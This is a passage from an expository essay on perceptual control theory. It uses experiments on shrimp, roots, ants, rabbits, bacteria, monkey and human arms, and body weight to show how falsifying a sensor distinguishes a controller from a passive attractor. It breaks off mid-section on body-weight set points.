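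### A false reading is a disturbance from inside the loop

Powers came close to the sensor-falsification test without making it one of his steps. *The Dispute Over Control Theory* (Powers, 1993) considers where a psychologist's stimulus would enter a control loop. It has to enter at the sensors, because the reference signal comes from inside the organism. There it adds to whatever the controlled quantity is already contributing. Powers argues that, from inside the system, this is the same as a change in the controlled quantity, so the stimulus acts as another disturbance. That is why the heated room's reading settled at the same value with the stove as with the faulty thermostat.

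*The Nature of Robots* briefly mentions a similar case as a thought experiment, without measurements. A person keeps a cursor moving back and forth in a regular pattern. Powers writes that if a slowly swinging prism stood between the screen and the person's eyes, an onlooker would no longer see a regular pattern on the screen: "The subject controls the visual image, not the reality." The prism shifts only what the eye receives, not the cursor itself, so it is a sensor bias that changes over time. The thought experiment leaves open whether the person cares about the image or the cursor.

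Marken's example is a pilot who flies by instruments. The pilot controls the displayed pitch, roll and yaw, and what the aircraft itself does is an important side effect. Marken's own research is about which perceptions people control, so side effects matter less there. An experimenter who falsifies a sensor measures the side effect.

Powers and Marken supply the theory behind the sensor-falsification test and part of its procedure. They state that a control system holds its perceptual signal steady, and Powers adds that an influence at the sensor acts as a disturbance. Perceptual control theory's Test also requires the experimenter to find the sensor and show that control depends on it. The sensor-falsification test extends this procedure by biasing the sensor instead of blocking it, and uses how far the physical variable moves to tell a controller from a passive attractor.

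Blocking a sensor and biasing one can lead to different mistakes. Suppose the wires from the statue's strain gauges share a plug with the motors' power supply. Pulling the plug lets the statue tip, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the gauges were the sensors. Anything that disables the system will look like a successful block. A small offset leaves the system running, and we can use the algebra to predict which way the variable should move and roughly how far. Blocking is easier, though, because we can blindfold someone without knowing how eyes work, while producing a convincing false reading requires some knowledge of what the sensor responds to.

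The offset also deals with Hunter's loose controller. The figures below assume that each system responds in proportion to its error.

| System | Share of a lasting disturbance that remains | Bias response |
|---|---|---|
| Person tracking a cursor, gain of 30 | 3% | 97% |
| Loose controller, gain of 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| Stiff spring with an equivalent gain of 30 | 3% | 0 |

The spring resists disturbance as well as the person does, and the loose controller resists it least. A false sensor reading moves the loose controller by a third of the offset but does not move the spring. This test therefore groups the loose controller with the person, where Hunter thought it belonged.

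## What happens when an animal's or a plant's sensor is falsified?

Biologists were falsifying animals' and plants' sensors long before anyone modeled a heated room with an equation. Most of them wanted to know which organ detects gravity, distance or warmth, and assumed that the organism was acting on what it detected. Their experiments also provide evidence about whether a passive system would have behaved the same way. Some rule that out much more firmly than others, usually because they had better experimental controls.

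### Iron in a shrimp's balance organ

A shrimp has a pair of small sacs in its head, each with loose grains, called otoliths, resting on sensitive hairs. When the shrimp tilts, the grains press on the hairs in a different direction. It loses the grains when it moults, then uses its claws to put new particles into the sacs.

Alois Kreidl, a physiologist in Vienna, used this habit in work published in 1893. He gave freshly moulted shrimps only powdered iron to pick up. According to the Vienna academy's notice of the paper, he did the work at the zoological station in Naples, and the animals were completely normal, with otoliths they had made from iron. A magnet could then pull on the grains without changing gravity, the water or the rest of the shrimp.

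Schaefer (1894) reports in *Litteraturbericht*, the review section of a German journal, that Kreidl brought an electromagnet towards a resting shrimp from the side and above. The shrimp rolled about its long axis and raised the side nearest the magnet. When the magnet came from the side and below, the shrimp lowered that side. Its eyes turned in the opposite direction to its body.

When the magnet is above and to the right, and too weak to lift the grains, it combines with gravity to pull them downwards and to the right, as gravity alone would if the shrimp had tipped to the right. A shrimp that corrects the apparent tilt will raise its right side, as Kreidl's did. Schaefer reports that the geometry fitted exactly, but the second case is harder to explain this way. A magnet below and to the right also shifts the combined pull to the right, so the shrimp should again have raised its right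 side.

The directions alone don't exclude a passive explanation, because a shrimp dragged by its grains might also tip its near side up towards a magnet above it and down towards one below. Kreidl's case rests on the size of the forces. In his control experiments, only a much stronger magnet, held right up against the animal, could pull it through the water by its otoliths. The eye movements are further evidence, since a pull on grains in the sacs would not turn the eyes. The review gives no angles, so we can't say how large the response was, and it doesn't mention the obvious sham control, a magnet held near a shrimp with sand in its sacs.

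Kreidl also removed the balance organs, but the shrimps still kept themselves upright because their eyes took over. Shrimps with intact balance organs also stayed upright when their eyes were covered in asphalt varnish. Without either sense, they became badly disoriented. Blocking only one sensor would therefore have wrongly suggested that the shrimp didn't use it. The magnet revealed the balance organ's role while the eyes were still working, although the eyes may have reduced the response.

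The same method is much less informative in a single cell. The freshwater organism *Paramecium* tends to swim upwards, and one early theory held that its rear end was heavier, so it pointed upwards like a weighted float. A zoologist named Harper fed *Paramecium* iron, applied a magnet as Kreidl had, and defended a mechanical theory of this kind. But when iron is loose inside a cell, a magnet pulls on the whole cell and may simply turn it passively, as it turns certain bacteria that carry magnetic crystals. Lyon, another zoologist, had better evidence. He concluded that a passive *Paramecium* would sink head first, so it must do something to swim head up.

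### False light

Light makes this test easier, because it can mislead an eye without noticeably pushing the animal. Staddon, in *Direct Orientation and Feedback*, describes maggots that crawl away from light and find their direction by swinging their heads from side to side. If an experimenter turns on an overhead lamp only when the head swings to one side, the maggot crawls towards the other side. With the right timing, it will even crawl towards brighter light.

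Some animals compare the signals from their two eyes instead. Staddon models one that heads for a lamp. If θ is the angle between its heading and the lamp, the difference between the signals is A sin θ, and the animal turns at a rate proportional to this difference. It stops turning when it faces the lamp, because the difference is then zero.

The model also predicts that if a bias adds a false difference b, the animal settles where A sin θ + b = 0. A bias of half A leaves it heading 30 degrees to one side of the lamp, however quickly it turns. If b is larger than A, no heading cancels it, and the animal never stops turning. The animal also goes round in circles when an experimenter blinds one eye and lights the animal evenly from above, because turning no longer changes the difference between the eyes and the loop is open.

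When blinded in one eye, light-seeking animals circle towards the seeing eye and light-avoiding ones towards the blinded eye. Injury might also make an animal walk in circles, but simple lopsidedness would hardly explain why the two kinds turn in opposite directions. Staddon adds that immobilising or removing some of an animal's legs instead may slow its turning, but it still ends up facing the right way.

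### Roots on a wheel and roots beside a magnet

In 1806 the English horticulturist Thomas Andrew Knight fastened sprouting beans to the rim of a water-driven wheel 11 inches across. When the wheel spun upright at 150 revolutions a minute, the roots grew outwards and the shoots grew towards the hub. He then laid the wheel flat, so that the centrifugal force acted outwards while gravity still acted downwards. At 250 revolutions a minute the roots pointed about 10 degrees below the horizontal, and at 80 they pointed about 45 degrees below it.

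At 80 revolutions a minute, the outward force at the rim of Knight's wheel was almost exactly as strong as gravity. The combined force pointed outward and down at 45 degrees, so the roots grew in that direction. Knight had shown that plants orient their growth by force and don't distinguish gravity from the force of spinning.

A weight on a string tied to the rim would have hung at 45 degrees too. Knight himself thought that the root grew downward because the newly formed material at its tip was soft and sank under its own weight. The wheel could not test this explanation, because it changed the real force on every part of the plant. If the root has a gravity sensor, that sensor was reading correctly.

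In 1996, Oleg Kuznetsov and Karl Hasenstein found a way to falsify a root's gravity sensor. Cells near the root's tip contain dense, starch-filled bodies called amyloplasts, which sink to whichever side is lowest, and the root bends towards that side. *Some Information on High Gradient Magnetic Fields* explains that the field near the edge of a magnetised iron wedge is stronger than the field around it, so the wedge pushes away starch, which magnets weakly repel. Kuznetsov and Hasenstein placed such a wedge beside the roots of two-day-old flax seedlings, where it pushed on the amyloplasts about as strongly as gravity does.

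Roots that were pointing straight down curved away from the wedge, but only for about an hour. The effect probably faded because a root that bends away from the wedge leaves the strongest part of the field, while real gravity draws the amyloplasts back. The experimenters also put seedlings, magnets and wedge together on a device that turned once a minute, so that gravity had no constant direction. After two hours the roots had curved by 33 degrees on average. Roots lying on their side without magnets or rotation curved by 47 degrees, so the false signal produced about 70 per cent of the response to a real change in direction.

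A sagging root would have had no reason to bend sideways. The magnet could still have pushed the whole root, though, because a steep magnetic field also acts weakly on the water in its tissue. Thale cress provides better evidence against this than the flax angles do. Ordinary thale cress responded to the wedge, but a mutant that makes no starch did not. The magnet was the same and the mutant's roots were still full of water, so the starch made the difference. Starch may not be the whole sensor, since plants without it still respond weakly to gravity.

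Repeating the test in orbit has the advantage that the amyloplasts have almost no weight, but roots there also curve for other reasons because gravity doesn't keep them straight. *High-gradient magnetic fields and starch metabolism* (2022) describes a space experiment with field-mustard seeds in three chambers, two with magnets and one without. Among the roots that reached the magnets, 28 curved in the first chamber and 30 in the second. But 65 of the 80 seeds in the chamber without magnets also produced curved roots, which had bent around the germination paper. Curvature alone is therefore weak evidence that a magnet has falsified a root's sensor.

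### Ants that walk too far

Removing an insect's legs may only slow its turning, as in Staddon's example. A desert ant also uses its legs to help measure distance, so changing them falsifies that measurement.

The Saharan ant *Cataglyphis* wanders in search of food and then runs straight home across almost featureless ground. It gets the direction from the sky. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested whether it gets the distance from its strides. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a metal channel from their nest to a feeder. They caught the ants at the feeder, lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles, and cut other ants' legs short. Each ant then received a crumb and started for home in a parallel channel. When it thought it had arrived, it turned back sharply and ran to and fro, looking for the nest.

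| Legs on the way home | Usual stride | Where the ants searched, after normal legs on the way out | Where they searched, after the same legs both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 14.8 mm | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 13.0 mm | 10.20 m | – |
| Stumps | 8.6 mm | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Each distance is the median for 25 ants. An ant on stumps takes more strides to cover a metre, so it reaches its stride count too early and stops too soon. An ant on stilts goes too far.

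The last column is the sham control. The experimenters returned the ants to the nest and tested them again after they had walked out to the feeder on their altered legs. These ants had the same glue or injuries, but the step count from the outward trip matched their stride, and they searched in the right place. Injury would also tend to make an ant stop early, but the ants on stilts stopped late.

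Normal ants ran at 0.31 metres a second, so they covered 10.2 metres in about 33 seconds. Ants on stilts ran slightly slower, at 0.29 metres a second, so if they had been timing their runs instead of counting strides, they would have stopped at about 9.5 metres. From an earlier experiment with moving patterns, the experimenters estimated that the ants' view of the ground passing beneath them contributes under 8 per cent to their measure of distance.

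The size of the shift fits the prediction less well than its direction does. Strides on stilts were only 14 per cent longer, but the ants overshot by 50 per cent. The experimenters suggested that ants take longer strides when they run faster, and calculated that ants on stilts running at 0.48 metres a second would cover 14.25 metres, close to the observed distance. But the ants' measured speed was 0.29 metres a second, so this is only a possible explanation. On stumps, strides were 33 per cent shorter, which predicts about 6.8 metres, and the difference from the observed 5.75 metres was within the range of chance.

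A passive attractor at the nest, such as a smell that drew the ant in, could not have produced these results, because the test channel had no nest at 10 metres and even the normal ants were searching at an empty spot. However, the ant could still be running a set number of steps and then stopping. The second test shows that the outward journey sets this number, but neither test disturbed an ant on its way. An ant that relied only on its stride count would not notice if someone carried it two metres forward, and would overshoot by two metres. The experiment shows that the ant acts on a reading of distance, but not that it corrects every disturbance to the distance itself.

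### Warming the brain to cool the body

Body temperature is the closest parallel to the heated room, because an experimenter can warm the sensor and measure the body separately. Barbour (1912, *The Effect of Direct Heating and Cooling of Heat Regulation Centers*) did this by running water through a thin double-walled metal tube in a rabbit's brain and taking the rabbit's rectal temperature.

Inserting the tube gave rabbits a fever even before any water flowed, raising their temperature by an average of 2.65 degrees Celsius in spring. Comparing them with untouched rabbits would have been misleading, so Barbour compared each rabbit with itself. Water that reached the brain at 46 to 49 degrees lowered the feverish rabbits' temperature by about 1.5 degrees within an hour. Cold water raised it again, and Barbour could repeat both effects as often as he liked.

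A passive body would have warmed up, as a pan of water does when a hot pipe runs through it. The rabbit cooled while the tube was adding heat, which is strong evidence for control. Brain damage might also have stopped the rabbit producing heat, but that would not explain why cold water promptly reversed the fall in temperature.

The rabbit cooled itself by losing heat through its skin. Within two minutes of the start of warm flow, the blood vessels in its ears opened and the ears felt warm. Cold water made the vessels close, but the ears usually took more than ten minutes to lose the heat already in them.

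Barbour also had to separate the effect of cold from the fever returning by itself. In one experiment he operated on a rabbit on a warmed table and kept it in a hot room, where the tube raised its temperature by only 0.45 degrees in four hours. Running cold water through the tube then raised it by another 0.8 degrees in 50 minutes. After the flow stopped, the temperature returned to its earlier level within 40 minutes.

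Nobody measured the temperature of the sensing cells, which would have been between that of the water and that of the blood, so dividing the 1.5-degree shift by the excess temperature of the water does not give the bias response. Not every rabbit had time to settle, either. Barbour aimed the tube at the corpus striatum, which physiologists of the time thought contained the heat centre. Later work put the main temperature-sensing region in the hypothalamus, lower in the brain, and the tube's heat could have spread there.

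Later experimenters targeted the hypothalamus itself. Macmillan Learning's *The Hypothalamus Regulates Body Temperature* reports that cooling the hypothalamus in ground squirrels raised their metabolic rate and body temperature, and heating it lowered both.

Neuroscientists can now falsify the temperature signal without heating anything. In 2016 Chan Lek Tan, Zachary Knight and colleagues identified neurons at the front of the mouse hypothalamus that become active in warm surroundings. They made these neurons sensitive to light, then used light to activate them. The mice produced less heat and lost more, their body temperature fell quickly, and they sought out cold places. That year another group used a drug to control neurons that carry a heat-sensitive channel called TRPM2. Activating these neurons lowered body temperature, and inhibiting them raised it.

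These experiments avoid the heat that a warm tube adds, but switching a neuron on is a cruder intervention than biasing a sensor. Light can keep the neurons firing however cold the mouse becomes, so that part of the feedback loop is open. The mouse's final temperature then depends on how strongly the experimenters drive the neurons and on any other sensors that counteract the cooling. Stimulating a nerve that only carries the signal to lose heat would also cool the mouse, so the recordings showing that the neurons respond to warmth are as important as the cooling.

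### One set point or several responses

These results show that body temperature depends on a sensed signal, but not that the brain holds a single value for the right temperature. The physiologist Andrej Romanovsky argued in 2007 that the brain holds no such value.

In Romanovsky's account, shivering, sweating, the narrowing of blood vessels in the skin and the other thermal responses run in separate loops. Each has its own nerve pathways in and out, and its own combination of skin and core temperatures that triggers it. No part of the brain averages these temperatures and compares the average with a set point. The loops coordinate because they all affect, and respond to, the temperature of the same body. He proposed the term "balance point" for the resulting temperature because "set point" suggests a single controller.

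The heated-room equation can describe a simple version with two loops. Suppose one loop produces heat in proportion to how far the body is below 38 degrees, with a gain of 5. Another adjusts the blood flow to the skin around 37.5 degrees, with a gain of 4. Without either, the body would drift to 30 degrees. In general, the body settles at

x* = (x₀ + G₁r₁ + G₂r₂) / (1 + G₁ + G₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two loops' reference values and G₁ and G₂ their gains. Here that is (30 + 190 + 150)/10 = 37 degrees. Neither loop contains the number 37. A single controller with a gain of 9 and a set point of about 37.8 would also settle at 37.

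If the sensors of both loops read one degree too high, the body settles at 36.1, a bias response of 0.9. The single controller gives the same result, so an experimenter can't distinguish the two designs by heating a part of the brain that serves both loops. If only the first loop's sensor is biased, the body settles at 36.5, and if only the second's is, at 36.6. A balance point therefore differs from the water level in a bathtub, which has no sensor to bias. Romanovsky rejects an earlier proposal to drop the word "sensor".

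Several details of the heating experiments suggest separate loops. In one of Barbour's rabbits, the ears were warm two minutes after hot water began to flow, yet the rabbit was still having chills five minutes later, so it was losing heat through its skin while shivering. In another experiment, physiologists warmed and cooled the hypothalamus through an implant at the base of the skull. In a cool room, this changed the animal's metabolic rate and rectal temperature but not its skin blood flow. At a neutral air temperature, it changed skin blood flow but not metabolic rate or rectal temperature.

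A single controller could explain both findings. Shivering might take longer to stop than blood vessels take to open, and in a cool room the vessels may already be as narrow as they can get. The second experiment also shows that a test in a neutral room might miss control if it measured only rectal temperature.

In 1963 Harold Hammel and colleagues found that resting dogs and monkeys shiver in the cold even when the hypothalamus is at least as warm as in a neutral room, so skin temperature must matter as well. Hammel proposed that the hypothalamus has a set point that skin temperature adjusts. Romanovsky instead proposes that each response has its own weighting of skin and core temperature.

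An experiment could separate these explanations by falsifying the skin's and the brain's temperature readings independently and recording each response. If the animal uses one integrated temperature, the effect of a false degree at the skin, relative to one in the brain, should be the same for every response. If shivering depends heavily on the skin while panting depends mostly on the brain, no single average can be driving both. Barbour heated only the brain, so his experiment doesn't settle this.

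### Bacteria that swim to sugar they can't use

Bacteria are a difficult case because what they sense and what they need usually go together. Lecuit's lecture slides, *Cellular Motility*, reproduce pages from the 1969 paper in which the biochemist Julius Adler separated the two.

Adler pushed a thin glass tube of sugar solution into a drop containing the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. After an hour he rinsed the tube, spread its contents on a plate and counted the colonies the next day. Glucose drew about 187,000 bacteria into the tube and galactose about 125,000, after he subtracted the roughly 3,000 that entered a tube with no attractant.

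At the time, many biologists thought bacteria sensed the energy they got from food. Adler tested two mutant strains that could not use galactose. One had defects in the genes for three enzymes needed to break it down, and the other lacked those genes. Both still gathered strongly in galactose, which Adler had purified to remove traces of glucose. Normal bacteria ignored glycerol, although they grow on it. They swam to the amino acid serine but not to pyruvate, which they make from serine and readily use for energy.

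For the mutants, galactose is a false sign of food, but the receptor detects the sugar correctly. Adler's experiment identified the variable that the bacteria respond to, much as Marken's rectangle game distinguishes area from perimeter. It did not bias a sensor or measure a settling value that could shift.

Particles can collect in one place without sensing anything, so a passive explanation is still worth excluding. The thickness of the solution or its osmotic strength might have trapped the bacteria. Adler rejected this because only certain sugars and amino acids attracted them, and these worked in very dilute solutions. A better control comes from 40 mutants that Adler and two colleagues had isolated, which could swim but did not gather. One that they studied closely used up the serine around it, creating the gradient that its parent strain follows. It then spread out at random, whereas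 a physical trap would have caught it too.

A 1972 paper in the same slides comes closer to falsifying the signal. The researchers tracked single bacteria, which swim in fairly straight runs separated by brief tumbles that change their direction. Normally a bacterium climbs a gradient by running for longer when conditions are improving. When the researchers added serine evenly throughout the liquid, the bacteria tumbled less and ran for longer, although no direction was better than any other.

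## Does an arm reach its target by sensing or by springs?

A person with closed eyes can bend an elbow to a chosen angle and keep it there when something nudges it. The nervous system may do this as a thermostat does, by sensing the angle and correcting the error. Or it may set the muscles in advance and let them pull the arm to that angle like springs. Neuroscientists found evidence for springs when they removed the arm's sensors, but evidence for sensing when they falsified the sensors' signals.

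### Two springs across one joint

Muscles can only pull, so a joint needs at least two of them. The biceps bends the elbow and the triceps straightens it. An active muscle behaves roughly like a spring, since it pulls harder the further it stretches. Nerve signals can make it stiffer.

Let θ be the elbow's angle, which is larger when the arm is straighter. Suppose the biceps alone would bring the elbow to the angle θ_B and the triceps alone would bring it to θ_T, and call their stiffnesses k_B and k_T. The net turning force on the elbow is

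k_B(θ_B − θ) + k_T(θ_T − θ),

which is zero at the resting angle

θ* = (k_Bθ_B + k_Tθ_T) / (k_B + k_T).

If the biceps alone would bend the elbow to 40 degrees, the triceps alone would straighten it to 140, and the two are equally stiff, the elbow rests at 90. If nerve signals make the biceps three times as stiff, it rests at (3 × 40 + 140)/4 = 65. If they instead stiffen both muscles equally, the resting angle stays at 90 but the arm becomes harder to push. With a stiffness of 0.1 newton-metres per degree in each muscle, a steady push of 2 newton-metres moves the elbow 10 degrees, and doubling both stiffnesses reduces this to 5.

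This arm is a passive attractor like the bowl, but a signal can change its resting point. This is convenient, according to Indiana University's teaching note on the mass-spring model, because a command to adopt certain stiffnesses is the same wherever the arm starts. It also needs no feedback about when to stop, unlike a command to keep pulling until told to stop.

### Monkeys that could not feel their arms

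Andres Polit and Emilio Bizzi tested the idea in experiments published in 1978 and 1979. They trained three monkeys to point a forearm at a target without seeing the arm, and to hold it there for about a second for a reward. They then cut the sensory nerve roots on both sides of the spinal cord, so the monkeys could still move their arms but not feel them. On some trials, they unexpectedly moved the forearm just before the monkey began to point.

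Suppose the elbow is at 60 degrees, the target is at 90, and the experimenter shifts the elbow to 75. A command to move 30 degrees would take it to 105, while a command that sets a resting angle of 90 would still take it to 90. The monkeys' arms moved accurately to the target both before and after the operation.

The result after the operation matters most because an intact monkey could have felt the displacement and allowed for it. Miall, Haggard and Cole (2017), in *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man*, add that the deafferented monkeys, which were deprived of sensory nerve signals, also reached the target when something pushed the arm towards or away from it during the movement. Blocking the sensor did not stop the correction, so that sensor would count as the wrong one in Powers's Test.

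When Polit and Bizzi changed the arm's usual position relative to the body, the intact monkeys could adjust, but the monkeys without feeling pointed to the wrong place. The biceps and part of the triceps cross the shoulder as well as the elbow, so moving the upper arm changes their lengths, and the same stiffnesses then balance at a different elbow angle. If the new posture raised both θ_B and θ_T by 12 degrees, an arm set to rest at 90 degrees would rest at 102, and a monkey that could neither see nor feel the arm could not notice the error.

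### An arm that left its target

In 1984 Bizzi, Accornero, Chapple and Hogan asked whether the resting angle jumps to the target or moves there gradually. In monkeys without feeling in the arm, they used a motor to push the forearm to its target early in the movement and then let go. If the resting angle had already jumped, the arm would have stayed there. Instead it moved back towards its starting point, then reversed and returned to the target.

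In a second experiment they held the forearm at its starting position while the muscles became active, and then released it. The longer they held it, the faster it set off, so the force pulling it towards the target had been building up gradually. At least for movements of moderate speed, the resting angle seems to move gradually from the start to the target, and the arm moves with it.

This became the equilibrium-point hypothesis, which Bizzi, Hogan and colleagues (1992) set out for movements of one or several joints in *Does the nervous system use equilibrium-point control*. On this view, the nervous system generates a movement as a series of equilibrium postures. The hypothesis is attractive because the brain would not have to calculate the forces that move the arm along its path, since the spring-like muscles would produce them.

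### People who cannot feel their limbs

Results from the rare patients who have lost the large nerve fibres that signal limb position give less support to the spring account. Nougier, Bard and Fleury (1996), in *Control of single-joint movements in deafferented patients*, asked two such patients to turn the forearm 20 degrees one way and then 20 degrees back, without looking. On some trials a magnetic brake secretly blocked the first turn. The forearm was already at the second target when the brake released it, so an arm seeking a resting angle should have stayed there. The patients always turned it 20 degrees anyway, which means they were commanding a distance and not a position.

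Miall and colleagues studied IW, who lost all sense of limb position below the neck at 19. In one experiment they moved his hidden wrist to a random angle and asked him to bring it to a target. He missed by 5.1 degrees on average, about as much as people with normal sensation in a similar study. But the recordings showed that he often moved to the middle of the range first and then to the target. When the experimenters told him to go straight there, his average error rose to 8.6 degrees and his errors became nearly three times as variable.

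The experimenters then had IW move between nine targets, 15 degrees apart, in long sequences without seeing his hand. He gradually drifted off target, so each movement began with an error that he did not know about. If he was commanding a distance, all of this error should remain at the end of the movement, giving a slope of 1 between starting and final error. If he was setting a resting angle, the movement should remove the error, giving a slope of 0.

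The slope averaged 0.95 for most of the intermediate targets and 0.26 for the two outermost, and it also tended to be lower at the centre. Recordings of muscle activity showed that IW reached the outermost positions by contracting one muscle group strongly and the opposing group very little, and the central one with little activity in either, which may explain the lower slopes. He seems to have a few resting angles that he can reach from any starting position, and to move a chosen distance to reach the other targets. Seven people with normal sensation had an average slope of 0.33 across all targets, compared with 0.75 for IW, so feeling the wrist helped them correct errors that his muscles left uncorrected.

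### Making a muscle signal the wrong length

Muscles contain stretch sensors called spindles, which fire more as the muscle lengthens. Vibrating the tendon tugs at them many times a second, making them fire as though the muscle were longer than it is. In *Proprioceptive illusions induced by muscle vibration*, Goodwin, McCloskey and Matthews (1972) vibrated the biceps or triceps tendon at 100 cycles a second and found that people misjudged the angle of the elbow, by as much as 40 degrees when the muscle was contracting. People thought the elbow was where it would have been if the vibrated muscle had been stretched, so vibrating the biceps made the arm seem straighter than it was.

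A false feeling might not affect movement, since the nervous system could move the arm without using that feeling. Capaday and Cooke (1981), in *The Effects of Muscle Vibration on the Attainment of Intended Final Position*, tested this in 15 people who moved a handle back and forth between two positions about 65 degrees apart with their eyes closed. When their biceps was vibrated, they straightened the arm 15 to 20 degrees too little but still bent it to the right place. When their triceps was vibrated, they bent the arm too little but straightened it correctly.

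In both cases, only vibration of the lengthening muscle had an effect, and the arm moved as the sensor test predicts. If the biceps signals that it is longer than it is, a straightening arm seems to reach the target early, so the person stops short. The unaffected movements serve as a sham control because the vibrator added the same weight and shaking in both directions. To explain the difference, Capaday and Cooke cite earlier recordings in which spindles fell silent while their muscle was actively shortening.

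Cooke, who was also one of the subjects, knew what the vibrator did and tried to compensate, but he undershot too. When subjects could see the arm's position on a screen, they did reach the target, although their first few movements often fell short and needed a small correction.

Vibration can also make a muscle contract by reflex, and a biceps that pulls harder would hold back a straightening arm even if the arm's position were judged correctly. The normal bending movements are only partial evidence against a general increase in pull, because a silent spindle would not trigger the reflex either. In both explanations, though, the undershoot depends on a signal from the spindles, not on the force of the vibrator. Capaday and Cooke did not measure how far the vibration falsified the sensed angle during these movements, so the size of the bias response remains unknown.

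### Springs and sensing in the same arm

Both sets of results can hold if an arm has spring-like muscles and also corrects itself by sensing. Suppose the muscles, with a combined stiffness k, have a resting angle of 120 degrees, and a sensed correction of strength g also aims for 120. If the sensor reads b degrees too high, the arm settles where

k(120 − θ) + g(120 − θ − b) = 0, which gives θ* = 120 − b × g/(k + g).

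The fraction g/(k + g) is the bias response from the heated room, with g/k as the loop gain. If g equals k and vibration makes the elbow seem 30 degrees too straight, the arm stops at 105 degrees, 15 short of its target. If the experimenter instead cuts the sensory nerves, g becomes zero and the arm stops at its target of 120. An arm that can reach its target without a sensor may still use the sensor when it is there, so testing for that use requires falsifying the sensor rather than removing it.

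The same equation accounts for the monkeys' trouble with a new posture. If the new posture moves the muscles' resting angle from 120 to 132, the arm without feeling goes to 132. Sensing pulls it back to 126 if g equals k, and closer to 120 if g is larger. An intact monkey can also feel the remaining error and adjust the next command. The equation only shows that the findings are compatible, because the monkey and human experiments differed in training and task as well as species.

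Versions of the equilibrium-point hypothesis also differ on whether the arm uses sensing. *Development and verification of a physiologically motivated internal controller*, a paper on simulating muscles, describes an alpha version that uses no sensory input, a closed-loop lambda version, and a hybrid of the two. In the lambda version, which comes from the physiologist Anatol Feldman, the brain sets a threshold length for each muscle, and a reflex activates the muscle when it is stretched past that length. This reflex works much like a comparator, so a false spindle signal should move the arm, whereas in the alpha version it would have no effect.

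Miall and colleagues note Feldman's objection that cutting the sensory nerves removes the spinal reflexes. Polit and Bizzi's monkey experiments therefore show what muscles can do without reflexes, but they provide little evidence about the lambda version, which depends on those reflexes.

### What became of the equilibrium-point hypothesis

Lackner and Dizio (1994), in *Rapid Adaptation to Coriolis Perturbations of Arm Trajectory*, had people reach for targets in a slowly rotating room. Rotation pushes a moving hand sideways with a force that grows with the hand's speed and vanishes when the hand stops. An arm pulled by springs toward a fixed resting point should therefore still end on target. Instead, the reaches curved and ended to one side. People began to compensate after as little as one disturbed reach, even when they could neither see nor touch where the hand had landed. Lackner and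 Dizio concluded that the nervous system continuously monitors the arm's path and endpoint by comparing feedback from the limb with its own commands.

Measurements of the arm's stiffness raised a different difficulty. In *Human arm stiffness and equilibrium-point trajectory during multi-joint movement*, Gomi and Kawato (1997) used them to calculate where the arm's equilibrium point must have been at each moment. The equilibrium point's speed over the movement differed greatly from the hand's, so the brain could not have moved the hand by simply sliding the equilibrium point to the target. They inferred that the brain learns internal models, which predict how the arm will respond to forces. This inference depends on the muscle model used to calculate the equilibrium point from stiffness, and others have simulated ordinary movements with simpler commands.

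The idea of a resting point has held up better for still arms than for moving ones. In *Postural control of arm and fingers through integration of movement commands* (2020), Albert, Hadjiosif and colleagues had 27 people reach to a target and hold a robot's handle there. While a memory task distracted them, the robot slowly moved the hand away in various directions and measured the force with which the hand pulled back. The forces pointed towards a single spot near the target, as a spring's would. After people had learned to reach against a sideways force from the robot, the spot was about a centimetre to one side, but the stiffness was unchanged.

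Albert and colleagues suggest that the nervous system partly sets the arm's resting point by adding up the commands that moved the arm there. Older theories instead held that shifting the resting point moves the arm. Slowly displacing the hand still pushes it, so the measured springiness may come from reflexes as well as muscle.

The most recent assessment, *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited* (Mangalam and Stergiou, 2026), is more critical. It argues that the lambda version does not explain how the brain coordinates several joints or times their movements. It also cites experiments with unexpected loads and obstacles, in which people's corrections depend on what they are trying to do, a result that passive convergence on a fixed state does not predict. This criticism concerns the hypothesis as a general theory of movement and does not contradict the narrower finding that a monkey's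 forearm can reach a preset angle without feeling.

### A target without a comparator

A mixer tap works like the spring arm. Equal amounts of hot water at 60 degrees and cold water at 10 make water at 35, and opening the hot side further raises the temperature. Someone who finds 35 degrees comfortable can mark that position on the tap and return to it. The water will reach 35 degrees whatever temperature it starts at, and the user can choose another temperature by turning the handle. But nothing in the tap senses temperature, so if the boiler begins to supply water at 50 degrees, the marked position gives 30 and the tap does not correct it.

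An adjustable target therefore does not prove that a system has a controller. Unlike a thermostat's dial, the tap's handle and the commands to the monkey's muscles change the balance of flows or forces directly.

The comparison can happen earlier, when someone finds the right setting. Polit and Bizzi's monkeys learned their settings over many rewarded trials, and Albert and colleagues saw a similar process in people. The rule that turned movement commands into holding commands had not changed early in practice, but it had by the end. It changed most in people who made the largest errors near the end of their reaches. A slow loop that learns from errors can therefore set the resting point of an arm that does not sense its position while it moves. If Polit and Bizzi had rewarded the monkeys for pointing 10 degrees beyond each target, the arms would presumably have kept settling 10 degrees too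 far after the operation, which left no sensor to falsify.

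## Does body weight have a set point or a settling point?

A body might keep a steady weight without sensing it, just as a monkey's arm can come to rest at the right angle without feeling where it is. Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, calculate that a typical 45-year-old man in western Europe uses 5,180 megajoules of energy a year and gains half a kilogram. He therefore eats only 0.27 per cent more than he uses, a daily excess of about the energy in a cup of coffee with milk. This close match doesn't prove that the body contains a very precise controller, though people often conclude that it does. The running bathtub's outflow also comes to match its inflow, without anything measuring either.

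### Two equations for a steady weight

Weight changes when the energy a body takes in differs from the energy it uses. Fat holds about 9.4 kilocalories per gram and lean tissue about 1.8, according to *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* (Müller, Geisler and colleagues, 2018). A kilogram of gained or lost weight therefore holds about 7,500 kilocalories if three-quarters of it is fat.

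In the settling-point model, a person eats the same amount every day, and a heavier body uses more energy:

7,500 dW/dt = I − eW, so W* = I/e.

Here W is weight in kilograms, t is time in days, I is daily intake in kilocalories and e is the kilocalories each kilogram uses per day. Someone who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day and uses 30 per kilogram settles at 80 kilograms. Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014), in *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*, compare this to the water level in a lake, which settles as the bathtub's does.

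In the set-point model, the person also eats more when a signal of body weight falls below a reference value, and less when it rises above it:

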